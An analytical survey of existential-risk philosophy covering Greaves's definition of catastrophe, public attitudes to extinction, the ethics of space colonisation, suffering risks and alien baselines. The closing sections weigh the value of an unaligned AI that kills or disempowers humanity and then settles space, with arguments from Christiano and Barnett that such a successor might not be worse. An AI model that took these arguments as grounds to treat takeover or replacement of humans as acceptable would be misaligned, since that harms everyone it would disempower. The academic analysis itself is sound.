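where *E*(now) is the expected value before the event, *E*(event) is what it would be if the event happened, and *E*(extinction) is what it would be if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. She suggests that *α*, the fraction that counts as large, could be 90% or 50%. In the example with a 1% chance of the good outcome, the loss is 9.9/19.9, or 49.7%, so the event narrowly misses even the lower threshold.

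The numerator and denominator are both differences in value, so changing the zero or the unit of the value scale doesn't change the fraction. Subtracting the value that would remain after extinction also removes any value that doesn't depend on us. If aliens elsewhere enjoy lives worth a million units whatever humanity does, that million shouldn't make the loss of our future look small.

The test requires extinction to be worse than carrying on. Suppose the poor outcome is worth −50 because most lives in it are miserable. With a 1% chance of the good outcome, the expected value is 10 − 49.5, or −39.5, which is worse than extinction at 0. The denominator is then negative, so the fraction no longer measures a share of anything valuable. Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad. She acknowledges that some people disagree, for instance because they prioritize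 reducing suffering or because humans harm other animals, and says they would need a different benchmark.

Greaves's main reason for using expected rather than actual value is a case in which someone helps a stranger across the road. This slightly changes which people are later born and leads, a century later, to a permanent dictatorship. If an existential catastrophe is whatever actually destroys most of the future's value, helping the stranger was one. Greaves finds this a little strange but tolerable. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and refusing to help might just as easily have led to a similar one, so the case gives us no reason to avoid helping people.

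Defining catastrophe by lost expected value also has a difficult case, "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship has taken over the world and its advanced AI makes its rule permanent, but only the rulers know that. Suppose everyone else thinks there is a 90% chance that the dictatorship will fall, leading to an outcome worth 1,000, and a 10% chance that it will last, leading to one worth 10. For them, the expected value is 901. If they discover the truth, it drops to 10. The definition therefore seems to count the discovery as an existential catastrophe, though surely the takeover caused the loss and the discovery only revealed it.

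Greaves gets this answer by asking what the discovery would cause. Finding evidence that the regime was permanent would not make it permanent, so for the purpose of the test, the chance that it will fall should stay at 90%. The expected value then stays at 901, so the discovery destroys none of it. Philosophers call this way of revising probabilities counterfactual imaging. The usual method, conditioning, would treat the discovery as strong evidence of permanence and lower the expected value to 10.

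Greaves also uses an example to explain why she requires the loss to be permanent. In her example, a sadist creates so many tortured people this century that they outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, and then life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from extinction, but the long-run future is unharmed. Greaves considers the case unrealistic and suggests excluding it to keep attention on the dangers people worry about. Someone who maximises expected value would still have as much reason to stop the sadist as to prevent an equally large permanent loss.

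### A long potential and a short expectation

If the risk of extinction persists, humanity's potential can be vast while its expected future is short. Suppose each century humanity survives is worth 1, and the chance of extinction is 10% in every century. The best possible future might last ten million centuries, but the expected value is only 9, because this century contributes 0.9, the next 0.81, and so on. Removing this century's risk entirely raises the expected value to 10. If the risk is 1% per century, removing this century's risk raises the expected value from 99 to 100, which is the same gain of one century.

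A forum *Summary* of David Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward* concludes from a model like this that reducing extinction risk this century is not overwhelmingly important. The result depends on the risk staying constant. If the risk is 10% this century and one in a million in each later century, removing this century's risk gains about 100,000 centuries in expectation. Measuring by expected value therefore requires forecasting how risky the distant future will be, which nobody can do with much confidence. Measuring by the best possible outcome avoids this forecast but ignores how unlikely that outcome may be.

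### How the public judges extinction

Philosophers who think extinction is uniquely bad usually have a long and good future in mind. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether other people judge extinction the same way. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Choosing the second meant they found extinction uniquely bad.

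The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to different versions of the question. They then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and repeated two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% | 37% |
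| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| With a very long and very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

In the last version, participants read that humanity would go on to have a future better than today's in every conceivable way, without war, crime or depression. If 80% of people died, that future would come after a period of recovery.

The reminder alone had a large effect, so probably many people in the first group were not thinking about future generations at all. With 8.3 billion people alive, the first difference is about 6.6 billion deaths and the second about 1.7 billion. If future lives count equally, the second is larger if the survivors would have more than about five billion descendants, which doesn't require a utopia. Two other versions support this reading. In the British sample, the share rose to 44% when the victims were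 zebras and to 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. Sterilisation had a weaker effect in the American sample, where the share was 29% and the difference was not statistically significant.

Schubert and colleagues attribute the further rise, from 50% to 77% in the British sample, to the quality of the future. Certainty may explain part of the rise, because participants given the reminder read that humanity could go on to a long future, while those given the utopian version read that it would. The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes differently. Including them lowers the British figures to 19%, 39% and 67%, but the pattern is the same.

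Later surveys support the more basic finding that most people think extinction would be bad. In one of their American samples, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% thought so when the only choices were "bad" and "not bad". Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, let participants answer "neither good nor bad" as well. In two American surveys and one Chinese survey, between 66% and 70% said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad.

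Americans agreed that extinction is bad but did not make preventing it their top priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight social issues, extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another of their surveys, Americans gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction this century, but the median chance they required for prevention to be society's highest priority was 30%. In an experiment with 1,000 people, the researchers asked some participants to consider the death of everyone in a city of a million before considering extinction. This lowered the median chance they required from 20% to 9.5%, but they did not give extinction significantly higher priority over other issues than the other participants did.

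## 2012 to 2023: whether an empty universe is the right zero for space colonisation

Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe works only if humanity's survival would be better than its extinction. Some philosophers doubt that survival would be better if humanity settles space. They compare a settled universe with an empty one, which has no lives and so scores 0 on any view that adds up the value of the lives in an outcome. If the settled universe scores below 0, then each second of delay in settling space, which Bostrom counted as a loss in 2003, is a gain.

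Space would also stay empty if people never left Earth. But on Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, a settled galaxy would have so many more people than Earth that life on Earth hardly affects the total. For the same reason, Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018) treats human survival and space colonisation as nearly the same prospect.

### The zero point of a life

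In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) discusses a scenario from Kovic (2021), who wants rules for space to be set before colonisation begins. In it, ten billion people on Earth live roughly as well as people do today. Two billion settlers on Venus have chronic breathing problems because an attempt to make the planet habitable failed. Half a million people on Mars are even worse off, with wasted muscles and DNA damaged by radiation.

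Whether the Venus colony is better than an empty Venus depends on the zero point of a life, the level of wellbeing at which a life adds nothing to the value of the world. To use invented numbers, suppose that each person on Earth has 14 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, for a wellbeing of 10, and each settler on Venus has 6 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, for a wellbeing of 2. The Martians are too few to affect the sums.

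| View | One settler adds | Venus adds |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4 billion |
| Critical-level view, with the level at 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | −2 billion |
| Suffering counts double | 6 − 8 = −2 | −4 billion |

The total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any smaller population of excellent ones. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. A critical-level view avoids it by counting a new life as an improvement only if its wellbeing is above some positive threshold. But with the threshold at 3, this view has the awkward implication that adding the two billion settlers, whose lives are worth living, is far worse than adding one person in misery with a wellbeing of −10. Gottlieb notes that, according to several impossibility theorems, every way of ranking populations conflicts with some compelling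 intuition.

Unlike moving the zero of the whole scale, setting a critical level can reverse a ranking. A critical level of 3 subtracts 3 for each person, so it lowers the total for Venus by six billion and leaves the total for an empty planet unchanged.

Other views have no fixed zero point. The average view compares each new life with the average. Settling Venus lowers that average from 10 to about 8.7, so this view also counts it as a loss. It would favour colonisation if the settlers lived better than we do. Some utilitarians think we owe nothing to people who will never exist, and strict person-affecting views like theirs give no credit for creating happy people. Gottlieb finds this implausible. A milder version might give a future life a thousandth of the weight of a present one. The 10^15 expected future lives in his conservative estimate would then still count as much as a trillion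 present ones.

Gottlieb says that if the settlers' lives are worth living, most reasonable theories outside strict person-affecting views favour colonising Venus and Mars. He concludes this too quickly, because critical-level and average views can favour leaving both planets empty even then.

### How much happiness makes up for suffering

Gottlieb uses a thought experiment from the researcher David Althaus to find out how much weight someone gives to suffering. The person names the smallest *x* for which they would create a world where 100 people suffer extremely and *x* people live in a utopia. Someone who answers 10,000 requires 100 happy lives for each tormented one. Gottlieb compares this exchange rate with the ratio of good to bad that we should expect in the future. If there will be 1,000 such happy lives for each tormented one, that person should favour colonisation. If there will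 be 50, they should oppose it, and larger colonies would make the result worse.

For some people, no value of *x* is high enough. The strongest form of negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so no inhabited universe can be better than an empty one. Weaker forms count happiness but give suffering more weight, as in the last line of the table.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, first published 2011, last updated 2019), Brian Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that colonisation will cause more suffering than it reduces. Tomasik gives priority to reducing suffering, and his estimate leaves out happiness, so it isn't the chance that a settled universe would be worse than an empty one on the total view. Colonisation could easily increase suffering and still add far more happiness.

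Tomasik worries that settlers will make other planets habitable and fill them with wild animals, many of which will suffer. In Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization*, he adds that more computing power makes it possible to create more suffering, and that no precaution can eliminate the risk. Still, he doesn't advise people to block colonisation. He thinks those who want to reduce suffering should work to make a future in space more humane and compromise with people who support colonisation.

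Gottlieb is more hopeful about the ratio of good to bad. Farm animals suffer mainly because people want cheap meat, not because anyone wants them to suffer. Settlers could hardly raise cows in a space colony, so they would have a strong reason to develop meat grown from cells. The example is good but covers only one kind of suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz worry that future people will create conscious digital minds to do their work, and may care as little about those minds as people now care about chickens.

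Brauner and Grosse-Holz also try extending today's world into space. There are about 10,000 wild vertebrates for every human, and at least 100 million insects and spiders. Their model gives the future a positive expected value if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative one if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human counts for a ten-thousandth of a human under the first rule and a hundredth under the second. The sign therefore depends on how creatures are weighted, and nobody knows how to choose the weights. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that changing other assumptions could reverse the sign again.

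### War between the stars

Phil Torres argued in a 2018 article that colonisation would lead to catastrophic wars. John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) reconstructs the argument. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people without a government would fight over resources, out of fear and for reputation, until they accepted a state strong enough to stop them. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus), Torres compares such a state to a referee. Torres thinks no referee could control space, because the colonies would be too far apart, their inhabitants would evolve into different species, and their weapons would be too powerful for deterrence to work. Torres concludes of colonisation that "the longer the delay, the better".

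The claim about government is plausible. Using a study of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, Gottlieb estimates that a government could control territory up to about six light months from its centre. That includes Mars, but the nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away.

It is less clear that colonies without a common government would fight. Danaher thinks isolation makes war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over, and he considers a crowded Earth riskier. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi think a star system could plausibly hold out against a much stronger attacker, because the attacker would have to hit targets from light years away and the defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Torres answers that future weapons might include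 particle colliders that create black holes able to swallow galaxies, though nobody knows whether anyone could build one.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2018) calls Torres's Hobbesian picture largely flawed, though he agrees that planners should take the risk of vast suffering seriously. He worries that arguments like Torres's will delay or prevent a flourishing future.

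Even if the wars happen, they may not make colonisation worse than an empty universe. A weapon that kills everyone at once brings the value of the future from then on to 0. That would be worse than staying on Earth if life on Earth would have gone well, but no worse than an empty universe. The total would fall below 0 only if the wars caused suffering that outweighed all the good the colonies had produced.

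Torres avoids this problem by replacing maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Maximin does not depend on probability, so it would rule out colonisation even if the chance of a terrible war were one in a billion. It would also rule out survival on Earth, where a tyranny worse than extinction is possible. Danaher similarly objects that guarding against every remote possibility would require extreme caution in many everyday activities.

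Daniel Deudney raised other dangers in 2020. For example, the technology that deflects asteroids from Earth could also aim them at it. Gottlieb replies that launch sites across the solar system would also let us stop natural asteroids sooner, so we have to compare the two effects. He adds that distant colonies could survive a disaster that killed everyone on Earth, though probably not one caused by hostile AI. He leans towards colonising space, but without much confidence.

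### What a joule buys

The comparison changes if future civilisations build minds to feel pleasure or pain. Carl Shulman's 2012 blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Reflective Disequilibrium) calls computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy "hedonium", and its painful counterpart "dolorium". Such hardware could be so efficient that all human and animal life would hardly affect the total.

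On a view that values only pleasure and pain, the value of colonisation is then roughly the expected amount of hedonium multiplied by its pleasure per joule, minus the expected amount of dolorium multiplied by its pain per joule. Shulman expects the two rates to be equal by default, in which case colonisation is good if future civilisations make somewhat more hedonium than dolorium. That conclusion is very sensitive to the rates. If a joule produces 10,000 times as much pain as pleasure, one star system of dolorium outweighs 1,000 of hedonium ten times over.

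In humans, the worst pain seems stronger than the best pleasure. Shulman thinks evolution explains this, because an animal loses far more offspring through a deadly injury than it gains from a single act of sex. Designers of artificial minds would not face this constraint. A commenter objects that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pain may be easier to produce. Shulman replies that evolution tied pain to damage and that an artificial mind needn't have the same connection.

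Knutsson (2017) argues that we can't say whether a joule produces more fear or more pride unless we know what counts as one unit of each, and he thinks pleasure and pain raise the same difficulty. One proposal is to use the smallest change a person can notice, but it is unclear what that would mean for hardware nobody has built. He also points out that dolorium might be easier to design than hedonium, even if both ran equally efficiently. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises the possibility that the best state is one without unmet needs, in which case no pleasure could match the worst suffering.

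These objections don't show that pain takes fewer resources to produce than pleasure. But Shulman's argument mainly removes one reason to expect a difference, without showing that there is none.

### What future people will want

The amounts of hedonium and dolorium depend on what future people want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz distinguish people who want what we would want after careful reflection, people who want things we don't care about, and people who want exactly what we would consider bad. They think the last group will be small because there are many more ways to differ from us than to be our exact opposite. They therefore expect future civilisations to make far more minds for happiness than for suffering, and expect this to outweigh the harm people cause through indifference.

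The number of possible preferences is weak evidence, though. MacAskill and Assadi warn against similar reasoning about how people will use resources. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors still makes cars. Likewise, cruel preferences may be a tiny share of possible preferences, but people already have sadistic and vengeful ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge this and reply that most human preferences about others are kind. This is a better argument, but it has little bearing on a future that humans don't control.

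They conclude that colonisation has negative expected value only on views that give fairly strong priority to preventing bad things. In their full case, they also consider who else might settle space if humanity doesn't.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that the chance for wiser descendants to decide about colonisation adds little to the value of humanity's survival. In their model, where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option of deciding later is worth 0.07. People good enough to call off a harmful colonisation would probably have colonised space humanely anyway, while cruel or indifferent people wouldn't call it off. Caleb Peppiatt's book *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) argues that nobody should begin effectively irreversible colonisation until robust safeguards against suffering exist. This proposal faces the same difficulty, because the people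 most likely to wait are the ones who least need to.

### When good has a ceiling and bad has no floor

Deliberate cruelty matters much more if value has an upper limit but no lower limit. Many people think a common-sense utopia is already close to the best possible future. MacAskill and Assadi ask them to consider its opposite, "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which a huge number of beings live very long lives of excruciating suffering, using all the resources of the solar system.

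Suppose this future is coming, and someone can build a machine that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts or make the inferno ten times as large. If an inferno ten times as large is ten times as bad, she should build the machine only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. (The paper says the chance must be below 10%, which is the right limit for the larger inferno.) MacAskill and Assadi find this at least fairly plausible. A utopia ten times as large doesn't seem anywhere near ten times as good, but a larger inferno does seem many times worse.

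To see what follows, set the utopia at a ceiling of 1 and an inferno in one solar system at −1. There are about 10^22 accessible star systems, so turning them all into infernos has a value of −10^22. If the chance of that is *q*, and humanity otherwise reaches the utopia, the expected value of survival is

(1 − *q*) − *q* × 10^22.

This is negative if *q* is above about one in 10^22, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 73 times in a row. Hardly anyone could justify so much confidence that the worst won't happen, so on this view painless extinction would be better than survival.

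MacAskill and Assadi present this as a problem for the view, not as their own judgement about survival. Some people put an upper limit on value so that tiny chances of enormous benefits don't outweigh everything else. Without a lower limit as well, tiny chances of enormous suffering outweigh everything else instead.

The argument works only if badness keeps growing in proportion to the number of star systems. The machine example supports that for a tenfold increase, but not for a 10^22-fold increase. MacAskill and Assadi also say that one could always make an inferno twice as bad by making it much bigger, which is a weaker claim. The next table compares three possibilities, again assuming that humanity otherwise reaches the utopia.

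| How badness grows | Value of the worst future | Survival is negative if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of star systems | −10^22 | 1 in 10^22 |
| It doubles whenever the number grows tenfold | about −4.2 million | about 1 in 4.2 million |
| It stops at ten times one solar system | −10 | 1 in 11 |

In the second row, badness has no limit, but the threshold is more than a thousand trillion times higher than in the first. At one in 4.2 million, it is still low enough to be worrying. For someone who thinks good and bad both grow in proportion to resources, the best future is about as good as the worst one is bad. If those are the only two possibilities, survival is good as long as the best future is more likely.

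On some views, a few terrible star systems could make the whole future bad. MacAskill and Assadi think different groups may divide space between them, and that a very few might try to produce as much bad as possible. Suppose ten star systems become infernos and all the others become utopias. A view that caps the good at 1 and counts the bad separately gives this future a value of −9, but the ten infernos would hardly affect the result on a view that adds everything up before capping the total.

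Measuring a future as a share of the best can hide these dangers. Suppose two prospects each have a 60% chance of reaching the same best feasible future, worth 100.

| | 60% chance | 39% chance | 1% chance | Expected share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prospect | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Second prospect | 100 | 0 | −10,000 | −40% |

The two prospects rate equally if judged only by the ceiling and the chance of reaching it. The expected share distinguishes them, but only if the scale extends below zero and somebody has estimated how bad the worst case could be. Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for the possible futures. In that comparison, a ticket for the second prospect has negative value.

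OscarD (2024), in *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, argues that people's priorities depend on the probabilities they assign to good and bad futures. He has found no particularly strong arguments for any one distribution and suspects that people rely largely on intuition. In the second prospect, replacing the 1% chance of the worst case with an empty universe raises the expected value by 100, while replacing the 39% chance of an empty universe with the best feasible future raises it by only 39.

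## 2018 to 2025: what aliens or AI systems would do with the same resources

In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggested that after human extinction, space might be used by a civilisation descended from other animals, by aliens, or by an AI that people had built and lost control of. Comparing a settled universe with an empty one leaves out this possibility, because it assumes that nobody else will use the stars if humanity stays at home. The reference state should then be the counterfactual use of the resources, meaning whatever would happen to them without us.

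In the earlier example, a utopia worth 100 added only 60, because others would have made something worth 40 from the same resources. If they would have created misery worth −40, the utopia would have added 140. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought the others might do worse than humans, and saw this as one more reason to prevent extinction. Some later writers have used the same comparison to argue that preventing extinction matters less than it seems.

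### Who else might settle the galaxies

In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill and Philip Trammell make two rough judgements. If only *Homo sapiens* died out, they think another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If no intelligent life from Earth settled our part of the universe, they think the chance that aliens would do so is perhaps about even.

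They give no number for the other species, but if the chance is 60% and aliens would settle the region in half of the remaining cases, there is an 80% chance that somebody does. By Ord's figures, a delay of a hundred million years would put only about 2% of the galaxies out of reach. This reasoning applies to a pandemic that spares other animals, but not to an AI that takes over the planet.

Whether another species would develop civilisation after us depends on how lucky our own ancestors were. Apes already have most of what evolution took billions of years to produce, but if the last step to civilisation was very improbable, there may not be enough time left on Earth for it to happen again.

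The estimates for aliens rest on more theory. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. They assume that advanced life must pass several "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. With *n* steps, the chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. Their middle estimate is six steps, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. Many small stars will far outlast the Sun, so on most of their assumptions more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today.

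"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" (2021) explains why humanity arose so early by proposing a deadline for civilisations like ours. Some civilisations, which the paper calls "grabby", spread quickly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent others like us from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise and see an empty sky, so any that does must arise early.

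Hanson and colleagues treat today as a typical date for a grabby civilisation to begin and estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. They infer the speed of expansion from our seeing no alien regions. If expansion were slow, we would see large ones, whereas aliens travelling at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after we first saw them. The researchers estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

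If that is right, humanity will get at most about 0.15% of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as within reach. Neighbouring civilisations would eventually take nearly everything humanity left alone.

But nobody has observed any of these civilisations, and the estimate depends on humans being a representative example of a civilisation that might expand, and on expansion being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises the possibility that machines spread without conspicuous signs, in which case an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues allow for a similar case, predicting that if alien regions look only subtly different and grow more slowly, astronomers will see the borders of those regions as many long circular arcs across the sky.

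Maxime Riché's *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025) estimates that if humanity never settled space, other civilisations would take 84% of the resources humanity would have had. The conservative estimate is 64%, which leaves 36% unclaimed. Riché derives both figures from earlier models by other researchers.

These figures depend on evidential decision theory, a disputed theory of rational choice which holds that a person should consider what her choice indicates as well as what it causes. In a vast universe she may have exact copies, and her choice is evidence of what they will choose. Universes with many civilisations tend to contain more of these copies, so they count for more in her decision. If she considers only what she causes, the universes that matter most are those where humanity is alone and has the most to gain, and Riché finds that others would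 then recover little. His 84% is therefore a figure weighted for making decisions, not an ordinary forecast of what aliens will do.

### Subtracting what aliens would have done

MacAskill and Trammell work out how aliens affect the expected share of the best, which they call *F*. They define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, and they use three quantities:

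- *f*∗ is the value of the best feasible future, ignoring aliens.
- *f* is the expected value of the future, also ignoring aliens.
- *A* is the fraction of the resources humanity would have used that aliens would use, on average, if there were no life from Earth.

They assume that when humans and aliens meet, they split evenly the resources that both would have used. They also assume that both put resources to equally valuable uses on average, and that value is proportional to resources. Their result is

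*F* = (*f* − *fA*/2) / (*f*∗ − *fA*/2).

The term *fA*/2 is the value that aliens would have produced with the half of the resources they lose to us. Without aliens, *F* would be *f*/*f*∗.

A direct count from the same assumptions gives a different answer. Call the resources humanity would use if it were alone 1. Aliens want a fraction *A* of them and get half of that, so humanity ends up with 1 − *A*/2. It produces *f*(1 − *A*/2) on average, or *f*∗(1 − *A*/2) in the best feasible future. In both cases the aliens lose *A*/2 of the resources, with which they would have produced *fA*/2. So

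*F* = [*f*(1 − *A*/2) − *fA*/2] / [*f*∗(1 − *A*/2) − *fA*/2] = (*f* − *fA*) / (*f*∗ − *f*∗*A*/2 − *fA*/2).

The published formula subtracts what the aliens lose to humanity, but not what humanity loses to the aliens. The error is easiest to see when *A* is 1. Aliens would then have used everything just as well, so our arrival should add nothing on average. The direct count gives 0, but the published formula gives *f*/2.

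The next table sets *f* at 0.1 and *f*∗ at 1.

| *A* | *F*, published formula | *F*, direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 6.9% |
| 0.91 | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 0% |

MacAskill and Trammell use the formula to show that aliens make *F* lower than people commonly think. That conclusion still holds after the correction, which makes the effect larger, especially when *A* is high. The third line corresponds to Riché's 84%, because he measures what others would recover as a fraction of what humanity would get. If *A* is 0.91, humanity gets 0.545 of the resources and aliens would have used 0.455 of them, which is about 84% of humanity's share.

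This also affects how projects compare. Without aliens, saving humanity from certain extinction adds 0.1, and so does doubling the value of what a surviving humanity does with its resources. If *A* is 0.5, saving humanity adds only 0.05, because aliens would have produced the other 0.05. Doubling the value of what humanity does with its resources adds 0.075, because humanity still holds three quarters of the resources it would have without aliens.

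The result depends heavily on the assumption that aliens would use resources as well as we would. With *A* at 0.5, humanity gains three units of resources for every one that aliens lose. If aliens would use the lost resources more than three times as well as we would, human expansion makes the universe worse. If their use would be worthless, *F* returns to 10%. If their use would be as bad as ours is good, humanity adds 0.1, the same as in a universe without aliens.

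Someone who discussed the assumption with Riché found it arbitrary. It assigns aliens the value that humanity's future is heading for now, rather than the value it would reach after people work to make it better or worse. Riché guesses that this choice hardly matters while our efforts change the value by less than 1%, but that it could matter much more to whoever chooses the moral values of the first superintelligent AI.

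### When an AI takes control

An AI that kills or disempowers everyone may then settle space itself. An example with invented values shows how the choice of comparison affects our view of this outcome. Suppose there are no aliens, and that the best feasible use of the accessible universe is worth 1, the average human use 0.1, and the AI's use 0.06.

| Compared with | Result of the AI taking control |
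|---|---|
| The best feasible use | 94% lost |
| What humans would probably do | 40% lost |
| Nothing | 0.06 gained |

Measured against the best feasible use of resources, a human-run future loses 90% of the possible value and the AI-run future loses 94%, so the takeover adds only four percentage points to the loss. How much to spend on preventing it depends on the difference between human and AI control, which is still 0.04 when both futures are measured against a baseline instead.

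On Greaves's definition with a threshold of 50%, the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, because it destroys only 40% of expected value. If there are also aliens, with *A* at 0.5, human control still adds 0.05. The AI produces 0.045 with its three quarters of the resources but reduces the value the aliens produce by 0.025, so it adds 0.02. The takeover now destroys 60% of humanity's expected contribution and passes the threshold, even though the difference between human and AI control has shrunk to 0.03.

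All of this depends on how valuable the AI's use of the resources would be. Paul Christiano discussed this question in a 2018 essay on unaligned AI, meaning AI that isn't trying to do what people want. He calls such an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0, a good successor has to be at least 90% as good as aligned AI. The AI in the table doesn't qualify, because its value is below the required 0.09. If aliens are included, the threshold rises to about 0.093, because extinction would leave them more of the universe.

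Christiano thinks many people accept AIs as successors too readily because they compare them with children. He finds it just as accurate to compare them with companies, and imagines an automated PepsiCo that spreads across the galaxies in pursuit of profit. He also thinks people tend to confuse whether an AI can suffer with whether its goals are worth achieving. If an AI can suffer, we should treat it kindly, but its goals may still not be worth achieving, and he thinks the goals matter more for the long-run future. He worries that developers will soon be able to build AIs that seem sympathetic without being good successors.

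Still, he believes that some unaligned AIs would be. His argument uses a plan he calls implausible, in which people simulate an Earth until evolution produces a civilisation there, then hand that civilisation control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and get another, which seems better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction. Selfish civilisations could exploit the arrangement by keeping their own world and taking a second. The simulators would therefore test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to others, and release them only if they would. We can't rule out that we are being tested, so we also have a selfish reason to be generous.

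Christiano admits that this sounds insane. It is also a poor guide to the systems companies build, which didn't evolve in a simulated Earth, but it weakens the claim that every unaligned AI would waste the universe. Forced to guess, he estimated that the AI's own flourishing would recover 25% of the expected value lost by building an unaligned AI, though he said further thought might lower this to 0% or raise it above 90%. He still strongly prefers aligned AI because it gives people time to think before they do anything irreversible, and he treats a good successor as a backup plan.

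### Barnett's human baseline

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett objects that people who apply the argument of Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* to AI confuse extinction with replacement. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the universe empty, but an AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. A total utilitarian should therefore count only the difference in value between that civilisation and the human one, and Barnett sees no strong reason to expect the human one to be better.

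Barnett considers two reasons why it might be. One is that unaligned AIs may not be conscious. He replies that consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so it may arise in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. An AI that enjoys making paperclips would have good experiences even if the paperclips are worthless, much as people get pleasure from luxury watches.

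The other reason is that humans may be more likely than AIs to fill the universe with happy beings on purpose. Barnett finds this weak because few people want to. People usually bring other conscious creatures into existence to use them, for example as meat. Most would rather preserve wild nature than replace it with something that contains more happiness, and they spend their money mainly on themselves and their families. AIs trained on human writing may absorb many human moral ideas, and perhaps fewer of the ones that conflict with utilitarianism.

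Barnett says aligning AI is clearly valuable for anyone who cares about the people alive today, and he doesn't conclude that a takeover would be fine. But he thinks substantially delaying AI is clearly good only for someone who values the human species for its own sake, a view he rejects as prejudice in favour of one's own species. A follow-up post, *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, develops this objection.

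Barnett is right about the baseline, but changing it doesn't by itself overturn Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed. In the reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, avoiding one percentage point of existential risk was worth a delay of ten million years. If an AI civilisation would be 60% as good as a human one, avoiding a percentage point of takeover risk is still worth four million years. The figure falls to one year only if the AI civilisation would be within one part in ten million of being as good as the human one. Barnett's argument therefore works only if the expected difference is practically zero or favours the AI civilisation. Uncertainty about which civilisation would be better isn't enough, unless the possibilities balance almost exactly.

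### The replies

Commenters on Barnett's post gave reasons to expect a difference. One argued that people who are still in control can hand over the universe later if AIs turn out to deserve it, whereas an AI takeover would be harder to undo. Barnett answered that this assumes human values are special, and that each generation already dies and leaves the world to successors with different values. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, added that keeping the option open is valuable only if the people in control would choose well.

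Greenblatt's main objection is that most of the value would come from resources that someone deliberately uses to create good lives, which he expects to produce far more value than ordinary economic activity does. If they produce 1,000 times as much, and humans devote 1% of their resources to this while AIs devote 0.1%, the human civilisation produces about 11 units of value for every 2 that the AIs produce. Selfishness in the rest of the population therefore makes little difference to the comparison.

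Barnett replied that an AI that gives itself intense pleasure for selfish reasons does as much good as one that gives the same pleasure to somebody else. Greenblatt thinks selfish beings would produce much less in total, because they have no particular reason to create more beings like themselves.

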